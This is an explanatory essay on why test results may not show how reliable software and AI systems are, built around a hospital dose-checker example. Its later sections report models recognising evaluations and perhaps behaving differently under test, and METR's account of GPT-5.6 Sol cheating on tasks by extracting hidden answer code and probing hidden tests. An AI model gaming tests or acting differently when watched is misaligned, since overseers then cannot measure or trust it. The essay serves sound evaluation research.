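In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing can't establish the failure rates that life-critical systems need. They consider a system, perhaps one that controls an aircraft, that must have at most a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. At a constant failure rate, that limit corresponds to an average of $10^{10}$ hours before a failure, or about 1.14 million years for testers running one copy. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate. The rule of three doesn't help, because it would require three times as many hours without any failure.

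Developers could also try to fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 98% after programmers removed one bug and 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Testing takes much less time for systems that receive inputs rarely and process them quickly. For a system that receives one input a day and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. The dose checker has a similar advantage over a flight controller, because a computer could run a year's prescriptions through it in hours or days. Scoring the results would take longer. To support a failure rate below one in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 prescriptions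 without a failure. If a pharmacist took two minutes to work out each answer, that would be 10,000 hours of work.

Some software can be scored automatically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, checked a control algorithm against a formal specification that a computer could run, at 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could test a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags on all 134 million possible inputs within a day. If the formal specification is right, testing every input settles whether the program meets a universal specification. The hospital could score the checker the same way on tidy prescriptions, using the three lines of code as the specification, but it still needs the pharmacist to score the checker on free text.

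Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no information about the failure rate, and the system runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

To an observer without strong prior beliefs, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for as long again. If the hospital's checker got all 1,000 test prescriptions right, it would have about a 50% chance of getting the next 1,000 all correct, and about a 1% chance of doing so for the next year's 100,000. An observer who already strongly believed the checker was reliable would get higher probabilities, but mostly because of that belief. In one example, an observer who wants to conclude from only 1,000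 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it beforehand.

The more widely a system is used, the lower its failure rate needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a requirement of $10^{-9}$ failures an hour allows about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Similarly, if 50 hospitals each used the checker on 100,000 prescriptions a year, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean 50 wrong answers a year. A test of 1,000 prescriptions would almost never reveal a failure at that rate.

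Both papers are about what people can demonstrate before they use a system. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) stresses that some systems prove extremely reliable in service. He also describes how experts assessed the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting that at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. The experts weighed evidence from testing, code analysis and the development process, and agreed that it supported only one failure in 1,000 demands. A review of the wider safety case found that this was good enough.

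### From "no failures" to "no faults"

The vendor might want to claim that the new checker has no faults left. Butler and Finelli observe that software doesn't wear out and is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". The failure rate of a deterministic program depends on how often users give it inputs that trigger its faults.

Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers also tend to find the most frequent faults first, so those that survive testing are mostly rare. After a long period of repair, we should therefore expect a clean test whether or not any faults remain.

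Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put a probability on the claim that a program is *perfect*, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. They treat the program as a random draw from all the programs its development process might have produced, which resembles the earlier idea of a probability over training runs. The probability of perfection is the probability of drawing a perfect program. The actual program is either perfect or not, and assessors use what they know about the process to judge which is more likely.

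Let $\pi$ be the probability of perfection before the test, and suppose that an imperfect checker would fail each trial with probability $q$. After $n$ passes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{perfect} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)^n}.$$

The hospital's 1,000 passes have the following effect, starting from two different priors:

| Failure rate if imperfect | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 1/22 (0.045) |
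|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99996 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5025 | 0.046 |

The test is excellent at ruling out a checker that fails once in 100 prescriptions, but almost useless at ruling out one that fails once in 100,000. In the second case, it would take about 294,000 passes to raise the probability of perfection from 0.5 to 0.95. The hospital doesn't know $q$, but if the vendor has already trained away the common failures, the bottom row is probably the most relevant.

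The prior also strongly affects what the hospital should expect next year. The observer with no information gave the checker a 1% chance of getting 100,000 prescriptions right. An observer who initially thinks the checker is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 prescriptions should give it a 73% chance after the same 1,000 passes.

### What could justify the prior

Claiming an even chance that the program is perfect therefore needs justification, and more testing of the same kind can't provide it, because 1,000 passes barely change the probability when faults are rare. Littlewood and Rushby look for other evidence, such as a very simple design, a formal specification that assessors trust to capture the critical requirements, and a proof that the program meets it. A test with no failures adds some support, but a single failure disproves the claim, and they would then replace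 the program entirely.

Even a proof doesn't justify a prior of 1. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain mistakes and that they apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, a proof that the three lines of code compare the dose with the recorded limit wouldn't protect a patient whose recorded limit was out of date.

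A developer's track record can also inform the prior. If a method has produced a perfect program in all $n$ earlier projects, and the assessor has no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Five successes give 6/7, or 86%. This requires the earlier projects to be similar to the new one, and someone has to know that the earlier programs were perfect. Establishing that poses the same problem as establishing that the new program is perfect.

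In the earlier example, the vendor's recipe for the trained checker produced 20 checkers that all scored 99%, so none was perfect. By the same reasoning, the next one has a 1/22 probability of being perfect, which is the lower prior in the table. Retraining on "every other day" may have improved the recipe, but there is little reason to think that fixing one misreading would make a perfect checker likely.

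The vendor also has little evidence from design or proof that the checker is perfect. Littlewood thinks claims of perfection for complex systems "will not be believable", and the software he has in mind, at Sizewell B, has about 100,000 lines of code that engineers can read. Nobody can read the checker's decision rule, and for some free-text prescriptions there is no exact specification against which to prove it correct. If the model's outputs vary between runs, a perfect model would also need to have no chance of failing on any run. The vendor therefore has no good grounds for a prior probability of perfection much above zero on the full task.

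A narrower claim might deserve a higher prior. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood claim possible perfection only for a program's timing, where perfection means never missing a deadline. They base the claim on analysing a deliberately simple program rather than measuring its running time. Similarly, the vendor could reasonably claim near-certainty about any narrow property of the checker that mathematical tools had proved.

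Alternatively, the hospital could seek perfection in a different program. Littlewood and Rushby developed their approach for systems with a complex channel and a simple backup, like the one at Sizewell B, where either channel can shut down the reactor. For tidy prescriptions, the hospital could run the three lines of code alongside the trained checker and send a prescription to a pharmacist if either one flags it. Suppose the trained checker misses 1% of excessive doses, and the probability that the three lines are imperfect is also 1%. The probability of missing an overdose is then at most

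$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000. The multiplication is legitimate because imperfection is a fixed property of the simple program and doesn't vary from one prescription to the next. The bound even allows for an imperfect program failing every time the trained checker does.

The hospital couldn't do the same with the failure rates of two trained checkers, because both may well fail on the same difficult prescriptions. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

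Pairing the checker with the simple program increases the number of false alarms, because either program can raise one. Both programs also read the limit from the same patient record, so a wrong limit could cause both to miss an overdose. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term to the bound for shared causes of failure like this one. If more than one patient record in 10,000 had a wrong limit that hid an overdose, this term would be larger than the one in 10,000 from the two programs.

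## Carrying the result from the test to the system's use

A neighbouring hospital is thinking of buying the version of the dose checker that passed 990 of its 1,000 trials. Both hospitals use the same ordering software and the same drugs, but 60% of the neighbour's prescriptions are for children. In the test only 100 prescriptions were for children, and they produced most of the failures:

| | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
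|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.03% to 0.80% |
| Children | 100 | 8 | 8% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

If the checker does as well on each group at the neighbouring hospital as it did in the test, its expected failure rate there is

$$0.4 \times \frac{2}{900} + 0.6 \times \frac{8}{100} \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9%. The checker is the same in both places, and both figures are correct for the prescriptions they cover.

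The estimate for the neighbour is rough, because most of it comes from eight failures in 100 trials. Given the interval for children, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. That is still precise enough to show that the checker misses the contract's 98% requirement there. Even if it never failed on an adult's prescription, the lower limit for children would give the neighbour a failure rate of $0.6 \times 3.5\% = 2.1\%$, which is above the 2% allowed. The same 1,000 trials therefore support the claim that the checker meets the requirement at the first hospital but not at the neighbour. They also show that the checker fails on children's prescriptions at the first hospital much more often than the 99% suggests.

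### The reference class problem

A *reference class* is the set of cases over which someone calculates a frequency. A night-shift prescription of liquid paracetamol for a four-year-old belongs to several, including all prescriptions, prescriptions for children, prescriptions for liquids, and prescriptions written at night. The checker may have a different failure rate in each, and it isn't obvious which rate is the probability that it gets this prescription wrong.

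Philosophers usually raise this problem against frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects rival views, such as those that treat probabilities as physical tendencies or degrees of belief, whenever they are informative enough to guide decisions. He thinks the question of what the probability really is can be dissolved, because probability is always relative to a condition. On his view, there is a probability of failure given that the patient is a child, and another given that the medicine is a liquid, but no unconditional probability of failure. He concedes that people must still decide which condition to use in practice.

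A hospital can settle the practical question by stating in its specification which prescriptions count. A vendor who advertises "99% accuracy" without naming the cases hasn't made a definite claim. The 99% may be objective in Longy's sense, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the process that makes it objective is the first hospital's own mix of doctors and patients.

Someone still has to choose the class, and a narrower one isn't always better. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. Suppose 20 of the 100 children were babies, and six of the eight failures occurred in their cases. The failure rate for babies would be 30%, which is more relevant to a baby than 8% is, but its 95% interval would run from 12% to 54%. Dividing the babies further by drug would leave one or two cases in each class.

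*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions, although they can't solve it for an individual one. A hospital deciding whether to install a checker for 100,000 prescriptions a year can therefore reasonably use rates for large groups, but the same data can't give a parent a single correct figure for one child's prescription.

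### Weighting failure rates by use

The calculation for the neighbouring hospital generalises easily. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the cases in use, and the system fails on a share $r_g$ of that group's cases, then

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g.$$

The weights come from records of use and the failure rates from the test. The method works only if the failure rate *within* each group is the same in use as in the test. If the neighbour's children are mostly premature babies and the children in the test were mostly teenagers, the 8% doesn't apply, and the neighbour needs different groups or a new test.

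Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, apply the same idea to harmful requests. They multiply the share of a benchmark's prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries of the same kind. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024, and query frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

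- *Self-harm.* The model failed to refuse 2.2% of the prompts, and such requests make up 0.05% of queries. The product is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, or one unrefused request in 91,000 queries.
- *Hate and toxicity.* The model failed to refuse 4.9% of the prompts, and such requests make up 0.14% of queries. The product is about $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$, or one in 15,000.

The benchmark failure rates differ by a factor of about two and the weighted rates by a factor of about six. (Two other rows in the same table contain arithmetic mistakes. For violence and extremism the table gives 1.15%, but its own inputs give 0.15%. For sexual content it gives 0.12% where the inputs give 0.9%.)

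Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, and aim only to estimate orders of magnitude. The assumption about rates within groups seems weaker. A model that refuses prompts written by the benchmark's researchers may still mishandle those from people in distress, who may write about self-harm differently. Not every request the model fails to refuse leads to harm, either. For the dose checker, weighting by frequency alone would make a tenfold overdose nearly irrelevant because it is rare, which is why the hospital's specification lists it separately.

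Yu and colleagues estimate how often American teenagers receive poor answers about mental health from AI. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the study's standard in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation gives ChatGPT 59% of the use and Claude 3%. The burden estimate combines a model's behaviour with its market share, so it doesn't help determine whether either model meets a specification, though a regulator with limited time could reasonably start with the more popular product.

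### Cases that the test leaves out

Weighting can't help with a group that never appears in the test. If the first hospital had tested only adults' prescriptions, the neighbour would have to multiply 0.6 by an unknown pass rate for children's prescriptions.

Kaur states this in general terms. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test cases, $P$ the distribution of cases in use, and $h(x) = 1$ when the system fails on case $x$. A test without failures puts an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$, the failure rate on cases like those in the test, but it bounds $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$, the failure rate in use, only with an assumption that links $P$ to $Q$. For example, suppose the system fails on every case in some set $A$ and nowhere else. If $A$ almost never comes up in the test but nearly always comes up in use, the system will probably pass every trial and then fail nearly all the time in use.

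One possible link is a limit on how much more common any kind of case is in use. If no kind of prescription is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the test, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] \leq M \times \mathbb{E}_Q[h].$$

Children's prescriptions are six times as common at the neighbouring hospital as in the test. If no other kind of prescription differs by more, $M = 6$. The retrained checker passed 1,000 fresh trials, which put an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. If children's prescriptions also made up a tenth of those trials, the limit at the neighbouring hospital is 1.8%, just under the 2% that a 98% requirement allows. But if that hospital treats premature babies and the test included none, $M$ is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

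Kaur also measured how far two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use. She compared their prompts with 9,089 real user queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection, both by the words they contain and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the user queries. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so doing well on both is weak evidence of how a system handles queries that neither covers.

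This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may appear, because their designers wanted prompts that resemble attacks, and most users aren't attacking anything. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and that no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare with the benchmarks. A difference in wording also doesn't establish a difference in failure rate. Still, the measurements rule out treating a benchmark's failure rate as an estimate for ordinary queries merely because nobody has pointed out a difference.

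### The same model through another interface

The way people reach a system also belongs to the conditions of use. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that programmers use. They tried each with and without web search. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, and asked each question three times in all four set-ups. This produced 4,812 responses within a week, with the following accuracy:

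| | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every row, and on SafetyBench it reversed the ranking of the two interfaces. On BBQ, the difference between the interfaces could be due to chance.

Repeated runs also gave different answers. The three runs disagreed on as few as 6.4% of questions, for SafetyBench through the API without search, and as many as 21.2%, for BBQ on the website with search. The study compared pairs of runs to separate the effect of the interface from this ordinary variation. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs disagreed on 4.3% of questions, two website runs on 8.2%, and an API run and a website run on 10.3%. With search on, only about 4% of the web addresses cited for a question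 appeared in both interfaces.

Encarnación and colleagues overstate parts of their case. On SafetyBench, accuracy was 85.9% for website answers and 88.5% for API answers. They describe the website answers as roughly half as likely to be correct, but that figure compares odds for the same question. They also argue, from six refusals in the whole audit, that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. Still, the audit gives good reason to test the configuration that people will use. If the vendor tested the dose checker through an API and the ward's version also looks up drugs on the web, the 99% result comes from a configuration that the ward doesn't use.

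### Conditions for going beyond the test

Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions for each extension of a benchmark result. Their conditions for a rate on further cases of the same kind (untouched test data, independent draws from one source, and a large enough sample) don't cover a move to other cases or to a decision. For those they add:

| Inference | Conditions | What the hospitals would check |
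|---|---|---|
| From one benchmark to related ones | Performance is similar on related problems and data; scores on one measure are informative about others | Whether the checker does as well at other hospitals; whether its pass rate is a guide to missed overdoses |
| From benchmarks to the task in general | The test problem captures what matters in the task; the data represent its different kinds of case; the measure reflects success | Whether the test includes free text, kidney results and all groups of patients |
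| From performance to a decision | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups, and has no undesirable wider effects | What a missed overdose costs; how children fare; whether doctors become less careful |

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a weaker claim may need less. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, where models did worse on a rebuilt test set. The researchers who rebuilt it attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had collected the new pictures. They doubted that the cause was developers gradually fitting their models to the old pictures, because newer models lost less accuracy. Other data sets also produced large drops, but the models' ranking changed little. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is better evidence about which models are better than about how often any of them will be wrong.

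A ranking can help a hospital choose between vendors, but it can't establish that the top-ranked system meets a 98% requirement. Rankings can also change when the mix of cases changes. A rival checker that failed on 1.5% of prescriptions for adults and children alike would rank below the original checker at the first hospital, where the original fails on 1%, and above it at the neighbour, where the original fails on 4.9%.

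### Systems that recognise a test

The hospitals could match the test to the ward in every respect they can think of and still get the wrong rate, if the system behaves differently when it is under test. Let $t$ be the share of test cases that the system treats as a test, and $u$ the share of real cases that it mistakes for one. Let $f_1$ be its failure rate on cases that it treats as a test, and $f_0$ its failure rate on the others. Then

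$$\text{rate in the test} = t f_1 + (1-t) f_0, \qquad \text{rate in use} = u f_1 + (1-u) f_0,$$

and the rate in use exceeds the rate in the test by

$$(t-u)(f_0 - f_1).$$

Suppose the dose checker classifies 90% of test cases and 20% of real cases as tests. If it fails on 0.5% of the cases it classifies as tests and 5.5% of the others, it will fail on 1% of test cases and 4.5% of real ones.

A confidence interval does not allow for this, because it reflects only chance in which cases the hospital drew. More cases make the interval narrower. With a million test cases, the hospital would have a very precise estimate of 1%, and the rate on the ward would still be 4.5%. The problem is the false assumption that test results are a sample of the system's behaviour in use. Kaur adds that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, every trial reflects that strategy, which limits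 how much can be learned from any number of trials.

The evidence for the formula's two factors differs. There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript to find out which kind the model took it for. The chance that a model gave a random evaluation transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a random real one ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best.

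These scores depend on the details of the method. About 11% of the variation in the judgements came from differences in which model had written the real-use transcripts, and using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues corrected for both. Their real-use transcripts contained disproportionately many coding sessions, and their evaluations disproportionately many short questions, so a test made from real prescriptions might be much harder to recognise as a test.

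Models also represent the difference between tests and real use when nobody asks them about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal states anyone can inspect, and found that a simple statistical model could separate the two using those states alone. In the family with published training checkpoints, the distinction was already present before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on example answers strengthened it.

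Neither result establishes that behaviour changes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising an evaluation, saying so in the written reasoning, and acting on it. Only acting on it affects the pass rate. Findings on whether models do so are mixed, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. When Abdelnabi and Salem manipulated models' awareness of tests directly, both the size and the direction of the effect varied by model. A test can therefore also make a system look worse than it is, for example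 if a model behaves recklessly because it has recognised that the setting is simulated.

For the dose checker, $f_0 - f_1$ may well be close to zero, since nothing in its training obviously rewarded care during tests. The hospital doesn't have to rely on that, because the gap also disappears when $t = u$. It could run the checker on live prescriptions for a month, with the same data feed and settings as in later use, and have a pharmacist score the outputs without showing them to the ward. Nothing in the checker's inputs would then distinguish the trial from ordinary work. But a month of live prescriptions might not include a tenfold overdose, so the hospital would have to write such cases and make them look real.

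## Checking whether the successes come from doing the specified task

The hospital could use a month of live prescriptions to measure how often the checker is right on its own ward. But as long as the ordering software keeps its faulty defaults, the hospital still couldn't tell System A, which calculates the dose, from System B, which relies on drug names. To tell them apart, it has to create prescriptions on which they disagree.

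### Changing the dose and keeping the drug

The hospital takes 200 prescriptions that exceed the patient's dose limit from its records, about two weeks' worth. In each one, it lowers the number of tablets until the dose is within the limit and changes nothing else. For example, "500 mg tablets, three tablets, four times a day" becomes "500 mg tablets, two tablets, four times a day", which reduces the daily dose from 6,000 mg to a permitted 4,000 mg. The hospital then runs the checker on both versions.

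System A flags all 200 originals and stops flagging 196 of them after the edit. The other four contain "every other day", which A misreads as "every day", so it still calculates too high a dose. System B gives the same answer to both versions every time, because the drug name hasn't changed.

Telling A from B takes far fewer than 200 prescriptions. If B changed its answer at random on one prescription in 100, a single changed answer would still favour A over B by a factor of about 98, and three would favour it by nearly a million. The other 197 are useful because a real system may work partly like A and partly like B. Beckmann and Queloz argue from research on the inner workings of LLMs that crude shortcuts and more general mechanisms coexist in the same model. A checker that worked out most doses but went by name for a tenth of these prescriptions would change about 180 answers, and the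 20 unchanged answers would involve the same few drugs.

A test is *discriminating* if its result would probably differ were some named rival explanation of the successes true. Lowering the number of tablets discriminates between A and B, but other rivals need other edits:

| Edit to an excessive prescription | Right response | Goes by drug name | Goes by number of tablets | Uses a standard adult limit |
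|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tablets, dose now within the limit | stop flagging | keeps flagging | stops | stops |
| Weaker tablets, dose now within the limit | stop flagging | keeps flagging | keeps flagging | stops |
| Patient's limit raised above the dose | stop flagging | keeps flagging | keeps flagging | keeps flagging |
| Fewer tablets, dose still over the limit | keep flagging | keeps flagging | may stop | keeps flagging |

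The last row is a control. Without it, a checker that stopped flagging after any edit at all would look perfect.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training strings either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or broke both of these rules. All the networks scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind. They were then tested on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting. Some networks accepted these strings, as a counting rule would, and others rejected them.

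A third, smaller group judged strings by the first bracket alone. These networks can't have been using that rule on the familiar strings, because it gets half of the bad ones wrong. A discriminating test can therefore reveal a rule that played no part in the earlier successes, especially if the test cases are unusual. The hospital's edits are less likely to have this problem, since a prescription for two tablets is as ordinary as one for three.

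### Severe tests

The hospital's first test lacked what the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls severity. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce worse agreement if the claim were false. If the test would almost certainly have produced agreement even if the claim were false, passing it is not evidence for the claim.

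The same test can be severe for one claim and not for another. The 1,000 trials were a fairly severe test of the claim that the checker is right on at least 98% of prescriptions, because a checker that is right on exactly 98% would score 990 or more in only about one in 100 such tests. They hardly tested the claim that the checker compares doses with limits, because B would have scored 990 too.

The requirement is difficult to apply literally to claims about how a system works. The system could be doing endless things other than comparing doses with limits, and nobody can say how probable 990 passes would be across all of them. Mayo recommends testing for one specific error at a time, which the hospital can do only for errors that somebody has thought of.

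### Kripke's argument about rules

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argues that the supply of possible errors is unlimited. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply his argument to AI. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

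$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

By that rule she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, so her record can't show that 125 is the correct way to continue. Being disposed to answer 125 doesn't make it the answer she should give either, because, as Kripke points out, people are also disposed to make mistakes.

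A calculator's behavior doesn't by itself show whether the calculator is working correctly. Wires melt and gears slip in real machines, and Kripke argues that only the designer's intentions make these events malfunctions. If an engineer had intended the wires to melt, the machine would be working correctly when they did.

For the dose checker, the question the argument raises is which outputs are right. The hospital can't settle this from the checker's record, but it can from its written dose rule. A determined sceptic would ask what fixes the meaning of that rule. Kripke's own answer appeals to a community whose members correct one another. The hospital's pharmacists are such a community, and they can rule on a prescription that nobody foresaw. Barman and colleagues observe that a benchmark is only a fixed record of such rulings.

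The argument also applies to which rule the checker follows. Discriminating tests can narrow down the possible rules, but never to just one. Suppose the checker reads only the first four digits of any number, so that it takes 12,000 mg as 1,200. If no dose in the hospital's tests reached 10,000 mg, this rule would agree with the dose rule on every case so far. A few five-digit doses would show whether the checker follows this rule, but not whether it misreads six-digit numbers. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) summarises Kripke as concluding that any function that fits the observed examples can be a valid way of extending them.

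In practice, testers concentrate on rules that training could plausibly have produced. For example, a system could plausibly learn to cut numbers off after four digits, but not to ignore every overdose from next March onwards. Intuitions about which rule is simpler are a poor guide to which one training will produce. Among the bracket networks, a routine setting that keeps weights small pushed two-layer ones towards the nesting rule and one- and three-layer ones towards counting.

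Barman and colleagues want evaluators to test whether a model can form a rule and apply it to new cases. They gave ten open-weight models 214 pairs of school maths problems. The problems in each pair had the same structure but different stories and numbers. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model scored about the same when they solved the second problem directly, with 91.6% for the larger and 90.2% for the smaller. When they had to write a formula for the first problem and use it on the second, the larger scored 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%.

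In another experiment, the models received a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out each step. On five-digit numbers, the larger Qwen3 model got 90 sums out of 100 right, but it wrote a correct set of steps for only 24 of those 90. On 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right.

Barman and colleagues take this kind of decline as a sign that models haven't acquired the rule, but that is doubtful for the Qwen3 model. A system that followed the rule but had a 2% chance of error at each digit would get about 90% of the five-digit sums right and 49% of the 35-digit ones, not far above the actual 39%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fits their interpretation better, since it fell from 82% to zero, where a constant error rate per digit would have left it at about 25%. The 24 correct sets of steps are more direct evidence, although the steps a model writes down may not match what the network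 computes. The new tests are also finite, so Kripke's argument applies to them as much as to the benchmarks they are meant to improve on.

### Passes obtained by cheating

A system can also pass in a way that the task forbids. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses software tasks to measure a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

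By "cheating", METR means improving the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It also packed code into intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
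|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed no conclusions.)

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, yet the largest figure is more than 20 times the smallest. Which figure to use depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that the model does the tasks as specified, a run that breaks the rules is a failure, and METR's standard method is right. If the claim is about ability, a run in which the model copied the answer doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem honestly. Counting that run as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success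 assumes the model could have solved the problem. Excluding such runs has a drawback too, because it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

A pass is good evidence that a system did the task only if the system would probably have failed without doing it. Even the lowest figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, because any cheating it missed still counts as success.

The dose checker could do something similar without ingenuity. If the hospital takes its test cases from old records, some may contain a pharmacist's later note, such as "reduced to two tablets". A checker could learn to flag prescriptions with such notes. The scorer would be correct to pass these outputs, since the original doses were excessive. But on the ward, the checker receives a prescription before any pharmacist has written a note. The hospital could find out how many of the 990 passes depended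 on the notes by deleting them and repeating the test.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a system's rule in its internal states. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained the kind of network used in LLMs to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions were very accurate. But when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed from one part of the data to another.

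Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated what such a network computes instead. They trained networks on simulated orbits and examined them with *linear probes*, which test how well a simple formula can recover a given quantity from the network's internal activity. When the network could use the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). The researchers conclude that the network was fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. When the network could use only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probes recovered the force almost perfectly.

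The ellipse-fitting network made the more accurate predictions. If a specification asks only for the positions of a planet circling a single sun, fitting ellipses is a good way to meet it. The method would matter if a second large body disturbed the orbit, because the path would no longer be an exact ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

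Likewise, the dose rule specifies an output for every prescription but doesn't specify a method. A checker that had memorised the daily dose for every combination of tablets and times would follow the rule as well as one that multiplied. The hospital needs to know whether the answers depend on the amounts and the patient's limit, but it doesn't need to know how the checker does the arithmetic.

Like edits, probes are limited because somebody has to decide what to look for. They can also find information that the network doesn't use. To check whether the network uses the information, researchers alter the internal state that represents it and watch the output. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers strongly amplified the state that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models, and the model responded that it *was* the bridge. An engineer might similarly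 find where the checker represents the daily dose, change 6,000 to 3,000, and see whether the flag disappears.

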